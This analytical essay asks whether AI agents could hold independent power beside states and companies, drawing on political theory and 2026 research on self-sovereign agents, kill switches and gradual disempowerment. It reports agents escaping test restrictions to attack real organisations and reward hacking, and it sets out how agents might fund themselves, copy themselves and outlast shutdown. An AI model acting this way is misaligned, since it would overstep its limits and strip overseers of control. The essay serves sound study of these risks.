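# Whether AI could hold independent power alongside states and companies, and what would follow in the long run

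## What independent power means for states, companies and machines

States and companies are the most powerful organised actors. They trade, build, employ and, in the case of states, tax and fight on a scale no individual could. People staff and fund them, and can dissolve them. Advances in artificial intelligence (AI) have led some writers to ask whether AI could become another kind of powerful actor, with resources and staying power that no human organisation controls.

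The AI systems that might hold independent power are AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as software, accounts and payments. Companies, governments and private people already run agents for their own purposes. As agents improve, some writers expect them to become a centre of power in their own right. Others think people will lose control of the institutions meant to serve them as those institutions come to run on AI, even if no AI system seizes power. Still others worry mainly about the few people who will control the best systems, while sceptics expect AI to remain an instrument of states and firms. Much of this dispute concerns money, law and force, but some of it is about what the word "power" means.

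### What power rests on

The historical sociologist Michael Mann, in *The Sources of Social Power*, defines power as the capacity to get others to do things they would otherwise not do. He traces it to ideological, economic, military and political sources, and holds that no single one determines how a whole society is organised. A slightly different list is more useful for comparing human organisations with machines: wealth, force, information and recognised authority.

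Wealth buys labour, materials and other people's time. *Sources of power*, a University of Sussex summary of Mann's model, calls force "the bluntest form of power". With recognised authority, such as a judge's or a tax office's, people follow instructions because they accept the office's right to give them. This authority covers roughly what Mann calls political power and much of what he calls ideological power.

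Mann's model has no separate category for information, but Richard Danzig's *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022) gives a reason to add one. Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, observes that the power of bureaucracies and markets has been proportionate to how much data they could gather. He expects the same of any future superintelligent machine. Even if it had weapons, it could not use them well without knowing about the weapons and their targets.

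Mann is more doubtful about knowledge. He separates collective power, which people gain by cooperating, from distributive power, which some people hold over others. He argues that science has raised collective power enormously, but that scientists have very little distributive power because they serve whoever already holds wealth, arms or office. He uses nuclear physics as his example. He is arguing against the sociologist Ralph Schroeder, who ranks science with the market and the state as one of the major autonomous structures of modern society. If AI resembles nuclear physics, Mann's view suggests that it will strengthen those who already rule. But the resemblance is imperfect, because an AI agent can spend money and carry out orders, unlike a body of knowledge.

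Power can also be harder to see than a command. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024) uses the political theorist Steven Lukes's three "faces" of power, which are prevailing in a decision, controlling which proposals come up for decision, and shaping what people want. A company can do all three by lobbying a legislator, growing too big for a government to let it fail, and teaching its customers to expect fast shipping everywhere. An AI system that drafts the options from which an official chooses already has some influence over the agenda, even if it never gives anyone an order.

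Some power works without anyone giving orders. Mann calls this diffused power, and markets are the standard example. The essay *The Third Artificial Intelligence* points out that the bond market sets the rates at which governments borrow. Politicians who displease investors may also face capital flight.

### Delegated and independent power

An AI system holds delegated power when it exercises power for a person or organisation that can still withdraw it. Automated share trading is an example. According to Danzig, machines were initiating about three-quarters of American stock trading by 2022. The programs can choose what to buy and when, far faster than anyone could approve each trade. But a firm supplies the money, takes the profit and can stop the program, so the power remains delegated despite the program's speed and autonomy.

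Independent power is the ability to get and keep resources and to change what others do, when no person, company or state can redirect or end that ability at will. The Catholic Church had independent power during its long contest with the kings of Europe. *The Third Artificial Intelligence* describes how a king who defied the Pope risked excommunication, which could dissolve the oaths of loyalty that held his kingdom together. No king could cancel that threat at will. The Church eventually lost the contest through the Reformation and the rise of stronger states, but this took centuries. Power can therefore be independent without being permanent.

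Companies fall between these cases. The law of a state creates a company, its owners can wind it up and a court can often dissolve it. Its power therefore looks delegated on paper, but a large company can be difficult to redirect in practice. Srivastava and Bullock quote the claim that big technology firms have effectively become "independent, sovereign actors" in the digital realms they built. They also cite a French government commission which conceded in 2024 that the country's lag in AI undermined its sovereignty. They themselves, however, expect states and technology companies to go on cooperating and quarrelling within the same structures of government, and do not foresee companies replacing states. That seems right as a description of the present. The example of companies also shows that "at will" is a matter of degree, because a government may have every legal right to shut something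 down but be unable to accept the consequences.

### States and companies as artificial agents

The idea that people have already built powerful artificial beings is much older than the computer. Thomas Hobbes opened *Leviathan* (1651), his defence of strong government written around the time of the English Civil War, by describing the state as an "artificial man", larger and stronger than a natural man and made to protect him. In his comparison, magistrates are the state's joints, reward and punishment are its nerves, and its members' wealth is its strength.

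David Runciman (2023), in *The Handover*, builds a history of modern politics on this image. He notes that Hobbes compared the state to a watch but never credited it with an intelligence of its own. Hobbes thought groups tended to be stupider than the individuals in them. The state does have agency, meaning that it can act in the world with a reach no individual has. It keeps working whether clever people or fools are in charge, as it was designed to.

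Hobbes called the state an "artificial person", and Runciman explains the phrase through the older sense of "person", a mask. A person in this sense is whatever we treat as the author of an action, whether or not it can think. Company law similarly treats a corporation as a legal person without requiring anyone to believe it has a mind. A corporation can own land, sign contracts, sue and answer for debts in its own name, and it carries on when its founders die.

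Runciman adds that modern states and companies took over because they are replicable. Earlier political and economic forms were hard to transplant, whereas roughly the same blueprint has worked in both Denmark and South Korea. He calls the resulting change in wealth and life expectancy the "First Singularity", borrowing the word futurists use for the transformation they expect from AI.

Danzig makes a similar comparison on different grounds. He groups machines, bureaucracies and markets together because all three process more information than a single mind can, and all do it by reducing reality to narrow inputs, which are bits for machines, entries on a form for bureaucracies and prices for markets. Each finds patterns in those inputs without understanding causes or context. This makes all three, in his phrase, "remarkably smart and remarkably stupid".

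The two comparisons differ because Runciman is interested in bodies that act, and Danzig in systems that process information. A market arrives at a price but does not act on it. Hobbes's state acts, but it is no cleverer than its members. An AI agent would both act and process information, which is one reason the older cases are an imperfect guide to it.

Engineers usually test a machine once and then certify it, but Danzig thinks that learning machines will need to be treated as organisations treat junior officials, with probation, audit, promotion to wider duties, and removal. His most immediate worry is how bureaucracies and markets will use machine intelligence. Reviewers have drawn a similar lesson from Runciman's book. Blake Smith, in the *Literary Review*, reads it as saying that the state and the corporation will be our best means of restraining AI, and Kirkus Reviews takes from it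 that AI is unlikely to master the world without guidance from states and corporations.

### What nobody in the organisation intended

States and companies are more than tools, because they often have effects that nobody wanted. In a market, buyers and sellers each pursue their own interest, and the result is a price that none of them chose. Danzig thinks this is what markets are for, since people would not need them if they could predict the outcome. In a bureaucracy, an official who may consider only what is in the record will sometimes reach a decision that anyone with a wider view would call unjust, and may do so while following every rule. Runciman extends the idea to global catastrophe, writing that "it won't really be us who did it" if war or the exhaustion of natural resources ends the world.

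However, the fact that an organisation does things no member intends is weak evidence that it has escaped its members' control. We would also need to know whether anyone inside could have stopped it. In his history of the same period, Mann argues that a small group of statesmen decided to go to war in 1914, and that one man was decisive in bringing about the Second World War. He sets those decisions among deeper causes, such as militarism and the rivalry of empires, but the people who made them could have chosen otherwise. A theory that attributes such decisions to "the state" tends to lose sight of those people. Eagleton (2023), in *David Runciman's armchair politics*, makes a related complaint that Runciman's book takes the supremacy of the state for granted and ignores its inequities.

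For most of history someone could, because these bodies have needed people for almost everything. Rose Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, a survey for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, sets out what that need has meant:

- Large undertakings need large workforces. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak. Whoever runs such a project has to persuade the staff that the work is good, or at least acceptable.
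- Governments live off their populations. Healthier and happier people work more productively, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel, so even a selfish government has some reason to look after them.
- Seizing or holding power by force takes cooperation. A few battalions have sometimes managed a coup, but they did it by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

Dependence of this kind gives people leverage only if they can withhold what the organisation needs. Runciman's examples include the slaves who built the pyramids and the migrant labourers who built the stadiums for the 2022 World Cup in Qatar, whose physical labour was needed but who had no say. Still, an organisation that needs workers, soldiers, taxpayers and officials has to deal with them, and Runciman notes that states and corporations have so far been unable to free themselves entirely from the humans who make them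 up. He suspects that thinking machines may change that.

### How large the existing powers are

According to Hadshar, no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%. Comparisons based on sales understate the gap between the largest states and the largest companies, because a company's sales include what it paid suppliers, while a country's output counts only the value added. Governments also have resources that no company has. The US federal government, for example, spends several trillion dollars a year and keeps more than a million people in uniform.

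Size alone does not make a state. Amazon needs 1.5 million people to run it, by Hadshar's figure, while Iceland is a state with fewer than half a million inhabitants and no standing army. Iceland has binding laws and a border that others respect, and it relies on recognised authority and treaties with stronger countries. A newcomer could count as an independent power without matching the United States, but it would need a substitute for whatever it lacked.

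### Four tests for an AI system

An AI system would have to pass four tests to hold independent power alongside states and companies. The tests cover most of what these institutions can do that today's AI systems may not be able to do.

1. It can pay for itself. States tax and companies sell. An AI system needs compute, meaning the chips and computing time that training and running it require, and somebody has to pay for that. As long as a human sponsor pays, the sponsor can stop paying. Some writers use the term "sovereign agent" for an AI agent that covers its own running costs and that no single party can shut down.

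2. It can hold property, or get by without that right. A company keeps its assets because the law treats it as an owner. An AI system would need similar standing or a workable substitute, such as a person or a company that holds assets on its behalf. The substitute counts only if the holder cannot simply keep the money.

3. Its instances can act together. An instance is one running copy of a model, and a single model can run as a great many copies at once. Numbers are not enough. Runciman describes a management-training game in which a team must cross an imaginary river, and the team needs both the combined strength to make the crossing and a shared decision about how to do it. A thousand agents that each finish a separate errand have the first without the second.

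4. It can survive a determined state. Governments can freeze accounts, cut off electricity and arrest helpers. They can also seize machines, because "the cloud" consists, as Runciman says, of hardware in data centres at particular places. The nearest precedents on the company side are the company-states, chartered companies such as the English East India Company that governed territory and waged war.

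An AI system's independence depends most on whether governments can end it whenever they choose. If any government can, the system keeps its income, property and coordination only as long as governments tolerate them. Those three would still help, since a rich and well-coordinated system would be harder to remove.

The tests suit actors, which have assets and can make decisions, so they can miss diffuse power of the kind that markets have. That kind of power could develop around AI even if no single system passed any of the tests. People might no longer be able to steer an economy full of delegated systems, even if each system's owner could in principle turn it off.

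### What AI agents can do in late 2026

AI agents can now complete long stretches of well-defined technical work, but they are much less reliable where the work calls for judgment. The usual measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and grades tasks by how long they take people. It published an update on 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*). OpenAI's figures for its own research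 work are lower. In October its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, up from 23% and 13% in March (TechRadar, *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November, argues from such company data that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. The objection is reasonable because real work is messier than a test, although OpenAI's own numbers also rose quickly. In a separate review, METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and credited most of the gain to the use of AI (Infobae, 2026, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*). Before publication, Anthropic removed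 most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders must take much of this on trust. Anthropic's researchers still use the models mainly as assistants. The agents in these accounts work on their employers' projects at their employers' expense. At OpenAI, the median expense for researchers' coding agents was $2,400 a day in October.

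## The view that AI agents will become a third centre of power

Some writers expect AI agents to stop being anyone's tool and become a centre of power beside states and companies. Their argument starts from the agents that firms already use. An agent does better at a long task if it keeps its compute, money and copies, so protecting them becomes part of the task. It can earn money by working. Its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run on many providers' machines at once, so switching off one machine does not end it. Groups of agents can divide up work as organisations do, only faster. No government can regulate every developer in the world, so somebody will eventually release such agents or lose control of them. The boldest proponents conclude that agents without owners are inevitable and that people should prepare to live alongside them.

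The argument does not depend on machines being conscious or hostile. A sovereign agent might sell honest work for years. It is not necessarily a rogue agent either, because if a developer launches it on purpose and leaves it to run on its own, it may never break an instruction.

### What makes an agent self-sovereign

The most detailed definition is in *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the National University of Singapore and the University of California, Berkeley, whose senior author is the computer scientist Dawn Song. The paper defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that keeps itself running by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans, decides and acts online without continuing human participation.

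Such an agent has four traits. Operational independence means it works without real-time human oversight. Resource autonomy means it can obtain and spend enough money or computing credit to keep going without a fixed human sponsor. Persistence means it can move or copy itself between providers, which makes it hard for any one party to shut down. Adaptive capability means it can change its strategies and tools when conditions change.

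An agent can have some of these traits without the others, and the authors arrange the possibilities in four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with accounts and compute that a sponsor supplies | The sponsor ends the process or revokes its access |
| 2. Self-funding | Hold money and earn at least as much as it spends | Its host shuts it down, however much money it has |
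| 3. Persistent | Start new copies that carry on when others stop | Defenders remove copies faster than new ones appear, or its income dries up |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Revise its own methods as markets and rules change | No single administrator can |

The agents that companies use today are mostly at the first level. Reaching the higher levels depends on two conditions. An agent funds itself when its expected revenue over some period at least equals its costs, which include running the model, renting storage and servers, paying for outside tools and transactions, and repeating failed attempts. A family of copies persists when new copies appear faster than anyone can remove them.

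The paper deals only with agents whose developers set the top-level goal, such as survival or steady revenue. The agent may change how it pursues the goal but not the goal itself. It is therefore less independent than the word "sovereign" suggests, because a person chose its purpose, even if nobody can now change it. A charitable foundation similarly keeps following its founder's wishes after the founder dies, though a court can alter or dissolve the foundation.

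How independent the agents are also depends on who gets the money they earn. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements: each copy keeps its own earnings, all copies share a fund with the developer, or each copy keeps a private reserve and passes part of any surplus to the developer as a kind of tax. They expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, because developers have a reason to build them. With a shared fund, the developer can weaken the agents by withdrawing the money, so much of their power is still delegated. Under the tax arrangement, the developer has an income but not necessarily any control. If they are right about the order, the first self-funding agents will mostly be built as business ventures.

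### Why an agent would protect itself

Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published a report on sovereign agents in November 2026. According to Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026), the report's thesis is that the next big risk is agents that never stop, rather than agents that go rogue on a task.

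According to the Romanian news outlet Digi24, Hayum distinguishes persistent agents from sovereign ones. His persistent agents are those that got past their restrictions during cybersecurity tests in the summer of 2026 and attacked real organisations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed such cases. A sovereign agent would pursue its own survival indefinitely, outside human supervision. The definition from Qu and colleagues at Berkeley and Singapore is instead based on whether an agent can fund and copy itself. Under that definition, an agent that sold translations, paid its own bills and gave away the profit could be self-sovereign without having survival as its aim.

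According to Hayum, an agent could become sovereign in three ways. Someone could tell it to survive. It could receive a task too long or too difficult to ever finish. Or it could conclude that continuing to exist is the best way to do what it was asked.

The first route needs only a willing person, and many people are willing. Hayum's example is Conway, a platform launched in February 2026, whose developers claimed to have made an AI that could obtain what it needs to exist, reproduce and evolve without human help. He notes that agents' abilities were limited at the time but have advanced considerably since. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes technical foundations for agents that own assets, make binding agreements and hold identities independent of any human operator. Its stated goal is for agents to be "genuine economic peers to humans". These projects are good evidence that people intend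 to create independent agents, but much weaker evidence that anyone has succeeded.

An agent could be given a task with no end point, such as "keep this shop profitable", but an open-ended goal does not by itself make the agent sovereign. The shop's owner can sell the business and end the agent's job, provided the owner still controls the machines and the accounts.

The idea that an agent would protect itself in order to achieve some other goal is partly right, because almost any long project fails if whoever is doing it disappears halfway through. But this makes survival useful only when nothing else will finish the job. An agent that expects another copy to take over has less to lose from stopping, and developers can also try to train agents to accept shutdown.

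The incidents of 2026 give this step little direct support. The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July did not copy their weights elsewhere or look for new compute. According to War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, OpenAI attributes much of their behaviour to "reward hacking", which means getting a good score by an unintended route. Some of the agents took steps that, by their own reasoning, could end their own runs, because the information would help the others. That is worrying for other reasons, but it is close to the opposite of individual self-preservation, and if there was any self-preservation, it was by the group.

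### Earning, copying and cooperating

AI agents can already earn some money. Qu and colleagues interpret two sets of benchmark results as showing that agents could cover their costs on a range of paid tasks. They also mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week, and a model, MiniMax-M2.5, whose maker puts its running cost at roughly a dollar an hour. At that price, a week of continuous running would cost $168, so the blogging agent's earnings would just have covered it, before the costs of storage, tools and failed attempts. The comparison is crude, because the two figures come from different systems and one good week does not show that an agent could support itself over time. The agents doing advanced research work at OpenAI cost far more.

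The paper acknowledges this gap. Its benchmarks mostly test one isolated task at a time, whereas a self-funding agent would have to find work, deliver it, collect payment and adjust when demand changed. Websites ban automated accounts. People can trick an agent into handing over its money by planting instructions in the text it reads. Most of the existing agents that hold cryptocurrency depend on a single source of income, usually issuing "meme coins", whose value depends on little more than online enthusiasm. Agents have been observed earning money, but the claim that they can support themselves for years is a forecast.

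Even an agent that supports itself may not become rich. If it can copy itself cheaply, so can its competitors, and the price of any work they all do will tend to fall towards the cost of running them. Qu and colleagues discuss this pressure mainly as a threat to human freelancers, and expect it to be strongest in entry-level and mid-level remote programming, but it would also affect the agents. An agent that earns just enough to pay for its compute has no money left to hire people or buy influence, which it would need to do to gain power.

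The authors warn that a sovereign agent built to maximise revenue could drift into fraud or spam, even if its developer didn't intend this, because those activities sometimes pay better. They expect alignment, which means training an agent to have the aims its makers intended, to reduce this danger but not remove it. They also foresee agents hiring people for physical work through existing platforms, which would let an agent with money act beyond the internet. A person might accept such work without much caring who was paying.

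To copy itself, an AI agent built on a large model needs the model's weights and expensive chips to run each copy, whereas a computer worm runs on whatever machine it infects, at no cost to its author. Anyone with enough compute can run a copy of an open-weight model, because its maker has published the weights. If the model is closed, the company that holds the weights can cut off access, which stops any agent that depends on it. Sovereign agents would therefore arise more easily from open models, unless a closed model's weights leaked.

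A small change in how fast defenders remove AI agents can determine whether the agents' numbers grow or shrink. As an invented example, suppose a family of 100 copies adds 10% to its number each week and loses 8%. After a year there are about 280. If the defenders remove 12% a week instead, about 35 are left. In practice neither rate would stay fixed, since the agents might adapt, as the fourth level assumes, and providers would learn to recognise them. Nobody has measured these rates for a self-funding agent in the open, and the persistence claim depends on them.

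AI agents have cooperated, but not yet in a form that resembles a company. About 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately joined the July attack, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, which cites METR's investigation. Proponents expect such swarms to develop their own hierarchies and cultures and to draw in agents built on different companies' models. That would go far beyond what happened in a single test on one company's machines. An organisation has to outlast the job that brought its members together, and it needs a way to settle disputes among them. War on the Rocks notes that some of the agents refused to take part in the attack.

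### How far regulation can reach

The hardest part of the argument to dispute is that no regulation reaches every developer. The British government used much the same reasoning when it rejected a "kill switch" amendment to a cybersecurity bill. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* reports the government's view that blocking access to models in Britain would not stop people building or misusing them elsewhere. In the United States, two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* explains that it would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to halt them. Such a law could help while a system is still on its developer's machines, but it would do little about a copy of an open model that someone is running in another country.

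Legal liability has a similar gap. Qu and colleagues point out that it assumes an identifiable owner who remains answerable, whereas a self-sovereign agent may keep working after its creator has lost interest or control. Some creators will not be deterred anyway, because they act from ideology, curiosity or malice. Qu and colleagues concede that centralised control would make such agents rarer, but say it would not eliminate them.

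Governments probably cannot reach every developer, but they do not have to if they can control what every agent needs. States have never caught every counterfeiter, yet they have kept counterfeiters from controlling the money supply. Every agent needs compute, which it has to pay someone for and which is housed in physical buildings. Qu and colleagues themselves favour measures aimed at the agent's surroundings, such as watching for unusual automated purchases of computing resources and making fully automated participation in some markets more costly.

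Hayum takes the same approach. His eight recommendations, as Digi24 and Novosti's *Najveći rizik AI su agenti koji teže sopstvenom opstanku bez nadzora* report them, include these:

- AI developers and government agencies should test for sovereign agents, and build secure environments in which to study them.
- Government and industry should form a joint group to work on the problem.
- New laws should strengthen the points where control is still possible, such as identity checks, cybersecurity and payment systems.
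- The United States should lead international efforts to limit the release of open-weight models, and to hold people who release sovereign agents liable for the harm they cause.

The limits on open-weight models would be the most contentious of these measures. They would restrict many people who have no interest in sovereign agents, and they could not recall models already in circulation. Tighter payment and identity checks have drawbacks too, but they would work even against an agent whose maker nobody could find.

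### Whether "inevitable" follows

One reasonable argument that a sovereign AI agent is inevitable rests more on arithmetic than on anything special about AI. Suppose the chance of somebody creating a working one is p every year. The chance of at least one appearing within n years is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 10%, an invented figure, the chance is about 88% after twenty years. Even a small yearly chance adds up over time, and many people could try to create such an agent, including some who openly want to.

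The calculation assumes that p never falls close to zero. It would rise as agents improve and fall as defences do, and nobody knows which will improve faster. Still, "very likely, sooner or later" is a fair reading of the evidence if it means that one such agent will appear.

To become a third centre of power alongside states and companies, AI agents would need to accumulate a surplus, act together over long periods and withstand governments that had decided to remove them. A single agent paying for one rented server would satisfy much of the definition of self-sovereignty without doing any of this, and it would matter to almost nobody. The main fault in the argument is concluding that self-sovereign agents will be a power because some will exist.

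Qu and colleagues reply that rare things can still matter. They cite early malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and blockchains, which all looked marginal at first but had lasting effects. They are right that rare things can do lasting harm. But botnets have troubled the internet for decades without becoming anything like a government or a large firm, because they can steal and disrupt but cannot decide how other people live. Blockchains are a better example, since they have kept running without a central owner and hold a great deal of wealth. Even so, people own that wealth and decide what to do with it.

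Hayum considers the danger serious but not inevitable. He warns that sovereign agents with a resilient, decentralised and untraceable infrastructure could cause an irreversible loss of control. A varied population of increasingly intelligent agents might then become permanent actors in society, able to attack critical infrastructure or train more capable successors. He thinks prevention is possible now, but that the time for it may run out if governments do nothing, and he wants the United States to prepare in case prevention fails. Some who regard sovereign agents as certain to arrive oppose a blanket ban, arguing that it would push law-abiding agents into crime.

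### Whether AI is already an actor

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), all at Harvard, argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that some AI systems already belong beside people, the state and enterprises as a fourth "societal actor", even before there are agents without owners. AI is fourth rather than third because they count people separately. The title refers to a gorilla in the corner of the room that nobody mentions while discussing AI as if it were a product or a piece of infrastructure.

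They call their claim "functional, not ontological", meaning that it concerns what AI systems do in society and leaves open what those systems are. Their precedent is the corporation, which courts and governments came to treat as an actor because doing so was practical. By the same reasoning, an AI system counts as an actor when others must arrange their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily bypass or override it.

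The authors name five kinds of power, and their examples help to show what each involves:

- Economic power: AI systems approve loans, make trades and rank sellers, which affects who gets paid.
- Epistemic power, or power over what people know: search engines choose which pages people see, and diagnostic systems interpret medical scans.
- Narrative power, or power over the accounts people hear of the world: AI systems write original material, and others decide which posts stay online.
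- Authoritative power: automated systems approve or refuse social benefits, and risk scores influence where police officers go.
- Physical power: driverless cars steer themselves, and navigation software redirects millions of human drivers.

This influence exists today, and the paper argues persuasively that it amounts to more than people using a tool. When a fraud-detection system freezes a customer's bank account, she is subject to a decision without using the tool herself.

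The bank, however, can unfreeze the account. It chose the system and can adjust or replace it. Almost all the examples have an owner of this kind, whether a bank, a police force or a technology company. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose testing whether the people affected can get round a system, but independent power depends on whether anybody can redirect or end it. The people affected cannot get round most of these systems, but the owners can redirect or end them, so the systems' power is large but delegated.

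The paper comes closest to a claim about independence in its discussion of "infrastructural embeddedness". Once an organisation has redesigned its procedures around a system and trained its staff to work with it, removing the system becomes very disruptive. The paper adds that even designers cannot fully interpret how complex models reach their results, so after a bad decision there may be nobody who can reconstruct what went wrong. Both problems limit an owner's control. But an organisation that cannot do without its software usually depends on the firm that supplies it, which gives that firm the leverage.

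The test is also rather easy to pass. A credit-scoring formula worked out on paper fifty years ago would pass, because it could have determined who got a mortgage and applicants could not bypass it either. The test does exclude markets, on the ground that a market has no identifiable source of decisions.

Their classification matters in practice because they want a constitutional system of checks and balances among the four actors, designed for liberal democracies with market economies. If the power really belongs to the companies and agencies that own the systems, the main checks should apply to those owners. Treating the software as a separate actor could even help its owners by giving them something else to blame. The proposal's best answer to this objection is that existing law often responds to a system's effects only after the important design choices can no longer be undone, and that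 nobody may then bear full responsibility for them.

### A power with its own legitimacy

Tim O'Reilly, the technology publisher, has suggested that AI could be a third force with its own source of legitimacy, like the medieval Church. Neither money nor copies of an AI system can supply that legitimacy. The Pope's power over kings depended on what their subjects believed, and people might likewise come to accept an AI system's judgment on medicine, law or politics over that of their own officials. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues observe that people and institutions already often treat AI outputs as reliable even when they are incomplete or false, and that this gives the systems power over what counts as knowledge.

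The Church, though, had its own clergy, courts and land, and controlled its own doctrine. Today, the company that makes an AI system decides how it answers and can retrain or withdraw it. As long as that remains true, public trust in the system mostly strengthens the company. The comparison would be much closer if people kept following a system after its maker had disowned it, or if they were so attached to it that no company or government dared to take it away.

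## The view that institutions will drift out of human control

People could lose control of their institutions even if no AI system became an independent power. Every system might still have an owner who could switch it off, while companies, governments and public debate responded less and less to what people wanted. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for this possibility. The paper uses its title to mean a loss of human influence that happens without any seizure of power, as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state.

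The argument is that institutions have served people partly because the institutions needed them. AI will remove much of that need, so institutions will have less reason to serve people, and people will have less leverage to correct them. Because each institution influences the others, losing control of one makes it easier to lose control of the rest. Eventually people may be unable to regain control.

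### Why institutions have needed people

Kulveit and colleagues apply the word "alignment" to institutions as well as to AI systems. An economy or a state is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. They consider today's institutions fairly well aligned for two reasons. People steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on human work and thought, so they have to keep people alive, educated and reasonably cooperative. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has lived in a society without it.

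The best evidence for this view comes from "rentier states", whose governments live mainly on oil or similar income. They need less from their taxpayers and tend to answer to them less. By contrast, the autocratic governments of South Korea and Taiwan needed skilled workers and invested in education, which helped to bring about democracy two generations later. But Norway was a settled democracy when it found oil, and has remained one. Established institutions can apparently survive when a government becomes somewhat less dependent on its citizens. Norway still needs its citizens to work and pay tax, however, so it hasn't tested whether those institutions would survive if the government didn't depend on them at all.

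People earn money by working, and their spending influences what companies make. Consumer spending accounts for about 70% of US output. As AI takes over work and labour's share of income falls, households will have less say over production unless they receive money in some other way. Companies will also hand over decisions about investment, hiring and suppliers to AI. Expecting automation can speed it up, because few people will spend years training for a job that may disappear.

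Culture has needed people to hold ideas and pass them on. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems that write, recommend and respond to material could remove that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared its conversations, the text entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models can now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. This shows that a pattern can pass from one model to another, but it is weak evidence that culture could do without people, because journalists and users did most of the spreading.

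Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and this need has so far restrained even selfish governments. AI would reduce it. A government with automated surveillance and weapons would have less to fear from soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd or who join a coup. The courts and the civil service might keep their outward form while AI systems drafted the laws, interpreted them and advised the politicians who voted on them.

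Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little say in decisions, much as many Indigenous cultures in North America have flourished artistically while remaining marginal within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to obtain necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Absolute disempowerment requires stronger assumptions, namely that people lose their income and savings and that governments stop protecting them.

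### How losses in one place spread

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can influence one another for good or ill, so they may not keep one another in check. Governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, but the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to sway both governments and public opinion. Companies that profit from replacing people will have similar reasons to lobby for it.

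Fixing one institution can also put more strain on another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. This solves the immediate problem, but citizens then rely for their livelihood on a government that no longer needs them and so has less reason to respond to them. This is the most persuasive part of the paper because it applies to the remedy most people would try first.

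Institutions could drift out of human control without any AI system wanting power. Companies adopt AI because it is cheaper, states adopt it because their rivals do, and individuals may prefer an AI companion because it is more patient than a friend. The drift could happen even if each system did exactly what its owner asked, so Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual AI systems with their users would not be enough. They say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing the drift.

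### Where the idea came from

In *What failure looks like*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) suggests that machine learning would make it much easier to pursue goals that are easy to measure. A police force, for example, could reduce reported crime by preventing crime or by discouraging reports. As trial and error by machines outpaces human reasoning, he expects efforts that only improve the measure to crowd out efforts that solve the problem. People would correct the measures until the system became too complicated for them to correct. In the second part of the essay, some AI systems seek influence and eventually take it. The argument by Kulveit and colleagues does not depend on AI systems doing this.

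Andrew Critch (2021) emphasized competition in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A "robust agent-agnostic process" is one that tends to continue regardless of who carries out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person stops to look in a window, the others keep going, and it makes little difference who is in front. Critch thinks competitive pressure to produce works the same way, so stopping one company from automating would leave the pressure on the others unchanged.

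### One company, step by step

Critch illustrates the process with a "production web", a network of automated companies that supply one another. His story is easier to assess for a single business. A company might sell windows for £100 each and spend £95 to make each one, including £30 on designers, programmers and clerks.

The company first replaces these staff with AI, which does their work for £10 a window, so the total cost falls to £75. Profits rise until competitors do the same and the price drops to £80. A company that had kept its staff would now lose £15 on every window. The shareholders are still firmly in charge. They can replace the directors, change the software or hire people again, as long as they accept the cost or find customers who will pay more.

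The managers are now the slowest part of the business. They take two days to approve a quotation, while a competitor's software takes a minute, and builders give their orders to whoever answers first. The board lets the company's own software set prices and choose suppliers, at first within tight limits. When the company loses orders because of the limits, the board relaxes them. Shareholders can still dismiss the board, and the board can still buy different software. Returning to human managers is harder, because the people who knew how to run the factory have left and nobody has trained replacements.

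Finally, the company automates its dealings with others. Its software negotiates with the software of the glass supplier, the haulier and the builders, and any firm that waits for a human signature gets worse terms. In one version of Critch's story, the banks automate too, and countries with loose rules attract so much business that stricter countries either relax their own or fall behind. The goods are cheap, so a competition authority that looks for harm to consumers finds little to object to.

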